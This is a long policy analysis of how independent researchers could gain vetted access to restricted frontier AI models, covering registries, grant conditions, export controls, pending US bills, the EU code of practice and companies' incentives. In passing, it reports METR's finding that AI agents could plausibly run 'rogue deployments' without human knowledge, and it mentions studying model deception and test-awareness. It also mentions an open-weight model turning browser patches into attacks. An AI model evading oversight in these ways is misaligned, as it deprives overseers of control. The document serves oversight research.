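Evaluators may come to depend on the companies they judge. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes shared funders, overlapping boards and frequent moves between AI companies and the forum's member organisations. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the organisations grew with money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its funding into AI safety.

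Such ties do not show that any particfinding was wrong. METR's report on Anthropic led to calls for regulation, which would be an unlikely result from a captured evaluator. The more persistent danger is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this. Declaring interests does not remove that incentive, because every evaluator has it.

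A registry could weaken the incentive by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. Companies can now approve even the individual members of an assessor's team, as OpenAI does with Transluce. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and an official body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Public grants would reduce the dependence on a small circle of donors.

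A lifetime ban on former employees of AI companies would exclude much of the available expertise. Few people outside these companies know how they train and monitor their models, and many of those who do used to work for one. A more workable rule would bar people from assessing a recent employer for a fixed period, and let them assess other companies if they declare the tie. Even then, a recent employee of one company might be tempted to find fault with a rival.

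The registry could also help companies avoid scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. If the panel approved only researchers the companies were comfortable with, a company could cite the list to justify turning everyone else away. The law or contract that sets up a registry should therefore state that researchers who are not on it may still study public models and criticise companies.

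### False confidence in credentials

Approval can make a person seem safer than anyone has reason to believe. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had died before any trial, and a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the department was right, the attacker was an established expert with all the professional credentials a panel could have required.

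Since the select agent programme began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with these agents at a regulated laboratory, and no illness has been reported among the public. But it is unclear how much of this safety record is due to the checks on people, since inspections and safe equipment also help and would-be attackers are rare.

That rarity makes screening difficult. Suppose 10,000 people apply to an AI registry and ten of them intend harm. A check that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the honest ones would perform well by most standards. It would stop eight of the ten but also reject about 200 honest researchers, so only about 4 per cent of the people it rejected would be dangerous.

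The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever dangerous applicants are rare. It is a strong reason to let refused researchers appeal, preferably to someone who did not take part in the first decision. The select agent programme's four failed appeals are weak evidence of how appeals to a panel on AI access would turn out, because the programme's refusals rest mostly on matters of record, such as a conviction, whereas the panel would often be making a judgement.

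It also means a registry cannot rely on screening applicants alone. The two dangerous people who got through would have valid approval and a plausible project. The company would have to catch them by monitoring how they used the model, as NTI recommends for biological tools, where even a count of each user's queries can reveal something odd. A security tester approved to study one program who began asking about a hospital's network should lose access until someone had asked why.

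## What federal money and law could require of AI companies

A panel could vet researchers, but it could not give them access to models that companies kept closed. A grant condition like the NIH's would not bind the companies. To require them to give vetted researchers access, the government would have to use its contracts, its export controls or a new law.

### Who pays for models and for safety research

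Investors and customers fund frontier training on a scale far beyond federal science budgets. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, has about $9 billion a year for all its fields.

Federal support for outside safety research is tiny by comparison. In 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million in grants for work on safe AI systems, in partnership with the charity Open Philanthropy. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy alone offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call. Both figures are old for this field and leave out safety work that agencies fund under other headings, but they suggest that many safety researchers could manage without a federal grant.

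The NSF also leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which has given academics computing time, data and access to models since January 2024. A federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot is much smaller and relies partly on donations from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That gives the government little leverage, since a company that disliked a new condition could stop donating.

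The Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a House draft would have given the centre $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private auditors, so it would not have created a large research fund.

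President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the budget office to find out whether existing programmes had grant money for applicants developing AI tools to detect software vulnerabilities. Like the companies' own access programmes, this clause favours security work over research on whether models do what their developers intended.

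The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a new independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. If this body paid companies for access as well as paying evaluators' salaries, it would offer companies something that an ordinary research grant does not.

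### What a condition on grants would do

If the NSF required registry approval for any funded project that used a restricted model, a professor with a grant would have to get approval or give up that part of the work. The company could still refuse access.

On its own, the condition would add paperwork for academics without giving them access to any restricted model. It would help only if a company agreed to give access to the people the panel approves, much as WiCell agreed to supply stem cells to NIH grantees.

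The Constitution also limits what the government can demand in return for a grant. The leading case for private recipients is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received federal HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for the American groups that had sued. It held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.

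The stem-cell rule is safe under that test because scientists may study ineligible lines with other money. An AI condition would also be safe if it covered only the funded project. A rule would be much easier to challenge if it cut off all of a university's grants because one privately funded staff member had published research on an unapproved model.

Courts can also strike down limits on publication inside a funded project. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause in an NIH contract that stopped Stanford University researchers from publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart device without the government's permission. An AI grant could probably require a short, fixed delay while a company repaired a dangerous flaw, but an open-ended government veto would closely resemble the clause that Stanford defeated. The First Amendment does not restrict a private company's redaction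 rights in the same way, though a court might rule differently if a federal agency wrote those rights into its grants.

Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), when Congress puts conditions on money for states, including their universities, it must state them clearly, and they must relate to the purpose of the money. Requiring registry approval for work on a dangerous model would easily meet the second requirement.

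### What would count as "derivation"

An AI scheme might also copy the Dickey-Wicker ban on paying for derivation. Three activities in AI resemble derivation.

The most obvious activity to bar from federal funding is training a new frontier model. A ban would be fairly easy to define, because training uses a measurable amount of computing, but it would achieve almost nothing. Companies would continue with private money, and the ban would mainly affect universities and national laboratories that wanted to build a large model for public research. Those are the places where outsiders might get full access to the weights without a company's permission.

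A ban on federal money for training would still matter to people who think it is wrong to race to build more capable models. They might not want to pay for that work, just as opponents of embryo research did not want to pay for deriving stem cells. But most of the risks a registry would address arise when someone uses, alters or steals a finished model, and the ban would not affect those.

Second, a grant condition could restrict fine-tuning of listed models. It would have a real effect because academics often fine-tune models, but it would also stop much of the research that a registry is supposed to help, including tests for hidden abilities.

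It is also surprisingly hard to say when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one. By a common rule of thumb, the computing that training takes is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶, so a researcher would need roughly 240 million such runs to reach the threshold from nothing. If a rule counts only the new computing, it will catch almost no fine-tuning. If it adds the computing that went into the original model, as California's definition does, even the lightest change to a frontier model could produce another frontier model.

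The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that did not become law, defined a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. Read literally, that could include a doctoral student. The European Commission's more practical guidelines of July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That is a sensible way to decide who has a developer's legal duties, but it does not show how dangerous the modified model is, because a tiny amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

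Fine-tuning should therefore require permission rather than be banned. The registry could approve it at Tier 3 and have the company delete the altered copy when the project ends.

The third candidate, distillation, makes the most workable rule. A researcher who trains a new model to imitate a restricted one ends up with separate weights that the company does not control and that anyone can copy. These weights resemble a cell line fairly closely, since both can multiply and travel without further help from their source. Grant terms could bar the use of federal money to train a general-purpose model on a restricted model's answers, unless the panel has approved the project and the new weights stay in a secure place.

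The term "general-purpose" would be important because safety researchers often use a model's answers to train a small classifier that flags dangerous replies. A classifier that returns only a score cannot do what the original model does, so it should be allowed. A small chatbot trained on the same answers is a harder case, and the panel would have to ask what it had learned to do.

The rule would have a narrow reach, because a funding condition would not affect a foreign company that distils American models for profit. A bipartisan bill announced by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) would address that problem by letting AI companies and security researchers share information about distillation attacks by foreign adversaries. The grant rule would at least keep the registry's own researchers from becoming another way for restricted models to leak.

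### The government as a customer

AI companies want federal contracts, so procurement gives the government more influence over them than grants do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* lists procurement among the ways the administration appears to be governing AI without a regulatory regime.

Most purchasing rules of this kind govern which models officials may use. For example, R&D World (2026) notes that the Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on government devices. A contract could also require the seller to let registered researchers study the model the government is buying.

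The authority would come from a 1949 law that lets the President set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. Courts have read it narrowly. In 2022 appeals courts refused to let the government enforce an order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, because they doubted that a purchasing law gave the President that power. The government has a clear interest in independent tests of a model it is buying, but it would be harder to use the law to demand access to an unreleased model that no agency planned to buy.

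A company can also give up federal contracts. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That is useful income, but small compared with a $40 billion funding round. Anthropic later quarrelled with the department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. RUSI concludes that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a request for supposedly voluntary access.

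The episode shows the risk of this route, because the government used its purchases to put real pressure on a company for reasons that had nothing to do with outside safety research. A procurement term on access for registered researchers would be safer in a standard contract for all sellers than in a deal negotiated privately with one company.

### Export controls and foreign researchers

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. In a letter on 12 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The stated reasons were concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible way around the models' safeguards. According to RUSI, Anthropic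 cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulty of complying. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the models returned on 1 July.

Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power over sensitive technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That power is of limited use to a registry because export controls can block access to a model but cannot require a company to grant it.

They can also interfere with approvals the registry has already given. Under the ordinary rules, an American who shares controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country and may need a licence. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons. The June letter instead used "foreign national", which, taken literally, could include permanent residents.

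University scientists are used to an exemption for fundamental research, meaning work whose results they intend to publish. It would protect them less here than they might expect, because it covers the results but not controlled technology supplied for the research. An Indian doctoral student in California could publish a paper about a restricted model and still need a licence to see its weights. The same student could freely download an open-weight model, because published technology is generally outside the rules.

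Ordinary queries used to raise fewer problems because the department's earlier advice on cloud computing distinguished using software on a remote server from exporting it. The June letter did not make that distinction and suspended all access for foreign nationals, including access that never involved the weights.

A registry approval would therefore need to state which nationalities it covers and at which tier. The registry could also ask the Commerce Department for a standing licence for approved researchers from allied countries, so that they would not have to apply individually. Even that would offer limited security, because the department could change the rules overnight with a letter to one company.

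### The June order and the September accord

The White House order sets up a system for government access to AI models, with only a minor part for researchers. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

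The order mentions researchers only once in this part, where it directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An independent researcher might therefore see an assessment of a model but is not guaranteed access to the model itself. A safety laboratory could in principle become a trusted partner, but the stated purpose of that early access is secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, which fits a power company or a bank better than a team studying deception.

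Anyone turned down would struggle to contest the decision, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. It also disclaims any mandatory licensing of models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no public criteria for trusted partners and that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. It recommends that the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what a partner would do with the access, and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments.

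Published criteria would help researchers more than the outside check would, as long as the list of functions included safety research. They would also make the trusted-partner scheme much like a registry, although security agencies would choose the partners.

Secrecy has already led to a lawsuit. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports criticism that agencies had disclosed very little about how they test frontier models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI has much of the technical knowledge that a registry would need, but companies and researchers might not trust its decisions if they thought the White House was making them.

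The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, followed on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before all the standards the auditors might apply are settled.

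An auditor hired under the accord has the company as a client. Such audits can be useful, but they differ from independent research. The auditor checks whether the company's controls are adequate, while a researcher may want to ask questions the company has never considered or would rather avoid.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Congress is considering bills that would replace at least some of these voluntary arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

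| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the models |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, voluntary for companies | Government agencies, then trusted partners |
| September accord | Signed, voluntary | Auditors hired by the companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations, with government approval before release |
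| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published an earlier version in July. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the regulator would license verification organisations and that every very large developer would have to retain one. The verifier would see unredacted material and assess whether the company was managing catastrophic risk acceptably. A company could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

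That version also contained a public federal registry of developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says it would have required companies to disclose who owned them, and would have required the government's auditors to report every year on whether the verification industry was still independent. Researchers could use such a list to see which companies work at the frontier, but it would not give them access to any of those companies. The annual check on independence would be worth copying in a registry of researchers, because their dependence on the companies is just as serious a risk.

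Another critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the July bill did little to set up the office that would implement it. If Congress later asked that office to vet researchers too, they could expect long waits.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest inside the companies, because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would also include civil penalties, incident reporting and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. It quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, as saying that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes".

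The bills' main features concern regulators, verifiers and companies, and outside scrutiny would come mainly from the government. Neither the sponsors' statement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes a right of access for independent researchers, and the comparison mentions none in the other two bills. Summaries leave things out, and all three texts may change, so a researcher hoping for access should read the clauses on outside experts and verifiers carefully.

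The MONITOR Act would be the easiest to adapt. It would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Congress could make access for registered researchers a condition of that approval. FRONTIER would help less. A verifier could hire registered researchers to work on particular questions, but they would then be working on the verifier's project rather than their own. SAFE AI's evaluators could hire researchers in the same way.

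Even a well-written law may give researchers access too late. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect only after 18 months. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. At that rate, a company would release about 11 more models before researchers could use any access the act gave them.

### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

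A company that objected to compulsory access would probably argue that the government was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and trade secrets can count as property.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could disclose research data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to get approval to sell pesticides. For several years in the 1970s, the law had promised to keep such data confidential if the company marked it as a trade secret. Congress changed the law in 1978 to allow more disclosure. The Court held that disclosing data submitted under the earlier promise could be a taking, but that Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the change, because it knew the terms and chose to seek approval anyway.

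Congress could follow the later arrangement by first announcing a duty to admit researchers, then applying it to models for which a company seeks approval afterwards. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would suit this approach better than a standalone order to open existing models to researchers.

A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), makes that less certain. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and defended this as a condition of being allowed to sell the rest. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government, and it distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous. An AI company would compare its model to raisins, and the government would compare it to pesticides. The government's argument seems stronger for a model that can break into banks, but the company might win if its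 model is harmless.

Requiring companies to admit researchers to their premises might also count as taking property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It made an exception for safety inspections that a business accepts in return for a licence or permit. A law that sent independent researchers into a company's secure room would have to fit that exception, and a court might treat academics differently from government inspectors. Tier 3 work through a remote interface would keep researchers off the premises, but the argument about secrets would still apply.

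A takings claim usually leads to compensation rather than a ban on the government's action, so the size of the company's loss matters. A trade secret loses most of its value when competitors learn it. If a researcher signs a confidentiality agreement and sees a few activations through an interface, the company loses little of measurable value. It would lose far more if researchers had a right to publish architectural details. Congress could lower the risk by letting researchers publish their findings about a model's behaviour while protecting its design.

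Researchers also need protection from lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, which companies can bring in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The act protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but this protection does not cover publishing a paper. An access law should therefore say that a registered researcher who follows the agreed publication procedure is not liable for what the paper reveals.

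### The European code's terms for outsiders

The European Union already has access terms that come closer to what independent researchers want. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to use outside evaluators before release, unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or a proper search has found nobody qualified. Companies are supposed to give these evaluators the "appropriate" access that Charnock and colleagues tried to define.

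The code also contains a duty that continues after release. Companies agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its raw reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. On the four-tier scale, this is Tier 2 access for people the company has not hired. The company must publish its criteria for judging their applications.

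The protections for evaluators are unusually specific. A company may not train its models on their tests without permission. It may not retaliate against them for publishing if they followed certain safety rules, and it may normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. By contrast, the terms of Transluce's pilot bar it from publishing any of its findings about OpenAI's internal models.

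Under the code, the company still decides which evaluators to admit. It judges how many are adequate and applies its own criteria, whereas under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act a public authority decides whom to admit. The code's duty after release also applies to models on the market, so it does little for someone who wants to study a model that only the company's staff use. It is debatable whether the duty covers a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale.

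Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The underlying AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office demand information and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. According to RUSI, AI companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office decides what the experts examine, so a researcher with a different question has to apply to the company.

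## Commercial reasons for companies to share or withhold models

Unless the law requires it, an AI company will give researchers access to its restricted models only if it expects to gain more than it risks. Stem-cell suppliers made a similar calculation, but sharing offered them greater benefits at lower risk.

### What a listing was worth to a stem-cell laboratory

A laboratory with a cell line on the NIH registry could supply any federally funded stem-cell scientist. WiCell, which supplied the H9 line, earned fees, and its parent foundation held patents. Every paper that used H9 made the line more attractive to other scientists.

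The laboratory kept its own stock, so it lost little by sending cells out. Even so, some suppliers, such as Reprogenetics, severely restricted who could have their cells.

Fees from researchers would add almost nothing to a large AI company's revenue, so the company needs some other reason to give them access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at a yearly rate of more than $65 billion, or about $7.4 million an hour. If 1,000 researchers each paid WiCell's old fee of $5,000, the total would equal about 40 minutes of that revenue.

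### What AI companies gain

One reason to share a model is that outsiders find faults. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI companies, describes outsiders who check a company's own tests, run different tests, or supply knowledge the company lacks. Repeating a test often exposes problems such as a biased scoring method or a result that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt. A company that can call on outside biologists and hackers also does not need a permanent team for every risk.

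A company can get most of these benefits from paid consultants who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the benefits give it little reason to admit an independent researcher who intends to publish.

Credibility is a better reason, because a consultant's private report does little to persuade the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and have them publish their reasoning and conclusions. It is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

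The value of an outside evaluator's endorsement depends on how much the evaluator can prove. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to "verify" a company's claims. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, so an evaluator's verdict rests partly on judgement that readers cannot inspect. On that view, a company gains more lasting credibility by releasing evidence than by finding a respected organisation to vouch for it.

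Anthropic has accepted at least one unwelcome finding from an outside evaluator. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

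An earlier review had worse terms. Anthropic had the right to veto it entirely, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, which is encouraging. But published reviews are a biased sample, because readers never see the ones that a company blocks.

There is less evidence that sharing models earns companies goodwill from regulators. Giving METR access helps Anthropic keep its pledge under the White House accord, but companies can choose their own evaluators, so the accord gives an unknown university group no extra leverage.

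### What they stand to lose

Anthropic counts information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to see only what they need and companies to protect training data and weights. Frontier releases are only weeks apart, so a training method that saved a rival even one month could be valuable.

Fear of copying is a weaker reason to refuse researchers ordinary queries to a model on public sale. A rival can already buy the model's answers, and a few hundred academics add little to the risk. Copying is a much stronger reason to withhold unreleased models or access to a model's internals.

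Companies also have to worry about attackers who target the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for querying public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

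Protecting company secrets takes a lot of organisation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest keeps information from most of METR's own staff. A two-person research group would struggle to match this, so companies have a legitimate reason to prefer a few established evaluators. This preference is also convenient for companies because they already know those evaluators.

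Giving researchers access can make a company look worse than its less open rivals. Suppose two companies have the same fault in their monitoring, but only one gives a researcher access. The public will hear about that company's fault and may conclude that its rival is safer, leaving the rival with even less reason to grant access.

Studying several companies at once reduces this penalty. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. METR chose not to invite comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for the companies to take part, but it also made the report less useful for judging which one was most careful.

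Finally, outside research takes staff time. METR thanked employees at all four companies for their substantial effort. If a typical project took two weeks of an engineer's time, 100 projects a year would occupy about four engineers. A large company can easily afford four salaries, but the people who understand an unreleased model well enough to help may also be the ones trying to make it safe.

### Few suppliers and cautious critics

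A stem-cell scientist who was refused by one supplier could often use another line from the registry. An AI researcher has only a handful of frontier developers to ask, and many questions require access to a particular developer's models. Studying an OpenAI model, for example, cannot show whether a Claude model deceives its users.

The shortage also gives evaluators a reason to be careful about what they say. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

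METR described the omitted claims as weak, so readers may have lost little. The exit terms are more worrying because a company could withdraw from the project without an announcement at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore know which companies finished but can't tell whether any others started and left.

METR was describing its own caution, not a threat from a company. There is less evidence of companies using their power deliberately. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, concluded from interviews and company documents that developers can favour research that matches their priorities or threatens them less commercially. They also found that companies might suspend the accounts of researchers who test for harmful behaviour, and that few had an adequate appeals process. The companies have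 changed their programmes since then but still have the same commercial incentive.

Some people who want better protection for researchers have acknowledged the shortage of evidence. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Deborah Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, said auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger, who coordinates a group that lobbies on security research, said that real examples of research abandoned for fear of the consequences would help the case for new laws. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers rarely record their decisions not to start a project.

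METR tries to limit its dependence on frontier AI companies by declining both their money and donations from their employees. This is expensive because, as Barnes explains, METR has to compete with these companies for staff.

Under Anthropic's test of independence, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is less clear because it accepts free computing from companies. A public grant could pay the normal price for that computing, but it could not buy queries to a model that the company does not sell, so METR would still depend on the company operationally to some extent.

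METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, and METR labels 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Stem-cell scientists gained a partial substitute for embryonic stem cells when they learned to reprogram adult cells. Open-weight models offer something similar to AI researchers, who can keep using a downloaded model without the developer's cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can run these models privately, adapt them and rely on them to stay the same. That stability helps other scientists repeat an experiment. But Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers of closed models gave too little information about changes to them.

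The main drawback is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a common index. Epoch AI, a research group, has made a similar comparison with its own index. The best source on cybersecurity is Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

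| Comparison | Lag | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average overall lag since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The first figure grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The current leader, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A laboratory that isn't allowed to use Chinese models has to accept the lag of American models, which is about six months.

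The true gap is probably longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Public tests can also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions but only four to six months on public ones. Those figures will have changed as new models came out, but the difference is a good reason to be cautious about estimates based on public tests.

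Research also takes time. If a team starts a six-month project today on a model three months behind, its results will describe abilities that the best public models had about nine months earlier.

The lag hardly matters for many questions. Researchers can use an open-weight model to develop methods for reading activations, to measure how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards, or to test whether one AI system can catch another cheating. *AuditBench*, for example, used versions of an old Llama model.

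Some dangerous abilities are also worth studying in open-weight models for their own sake, because criminals can download these models too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding that required no company's permission: GLM 5.3, the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

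Researchers cannot learn from an open-weight model what a more capable restricted model can do, or whether the restricted model behaves better when it recognises a test. They also cannot learn anything about the company that restricts it. METR could not have assessed the risk of rogue deployments from a downloaded model, because it needed to know how the four companies used and monitored their agents. Nor can researchers use a downloaded model to check a company's claim that it followed its own safety rules during training.

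The origin of a behaviour is hard to establish with either kind of model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. A researcher may therefore have all of a model's weights and still be unable to trace a deceptive behaviour to its source. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its data and training code along with the weights. Such a model would suit this research better than a more capable one whose training is undocumented.

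Stem-cell scientists still check reprogrammed cells against embryonic lines. AI researchers could similarly do most of their work on open-weight models, then request brief access to a restricted model to check whether the main result still holds. This would take much less of the company's time than hosting the whole project.

The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Developers can also stop publishing weights whenever it suits them.

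### Ways to make sharing more attractive

A fixed delay before publication has the best evidence behind it. METR sent the four companies in its pilot a draft one week before publication, and all four took part although none could veto the final report. The pilot shows that large companies will sometimes give up a veto, but it does not prove that they would accept a delay as their only protection, because these four could also redact their own information and leave quietly.

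How much time a company should get before a finding is published depends on the finding. A week may be enough to correct a factual error but not to repair a serious flaw. Software researchers have established customs for telling a supplier about a weakness before they publish it. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said AI had no equivalent. A flaw in a model may also affect every business that has built a product on it, and it is unclear who should tell those businesses. A registry could name a contact and a deadline in advance for each kind of flaw.

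Legal protection for researchers would place little burden on companies. Many speakers at the workshop wanted a "safe harbour", in which a company promises not to sue or ban anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows agreed rules. Geiger argued that existing protections for security testing should extend to problems such as bias and harmful answers. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, said these had reduced legal risks for participants and made models safer, though HackerOne has an interest in selling the programmes.

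This is decent evidence that experts see a need for a safe harbour, but weak evidence about how much extra research one would produce. A safe harbour would mainly help people who can already query a model, because a promise not to sue does not give them access to a restricted one. An AI registry could include the promise in every approval, so that researchers would not have to interpret each company's terms themselves.

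Companies may also want legal protection, since a researcher's report could later help a regulator prove that they knew about a fault. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that a White House task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. The government could also limit liability for faults that registered researchers find, provided the company repairs them promptly. So far, however, the task force's proposal is only a recommendation, and there is no record of it making companies more open.

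The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says outside assessment cannot grow to the necessary scale without a sustainable source of funding. Companies could address this by paying into a common fund, and an evaluator that annoyed one of them would then lose only part of its funding. They could also share the cost of a secure interface instead of each building their own.

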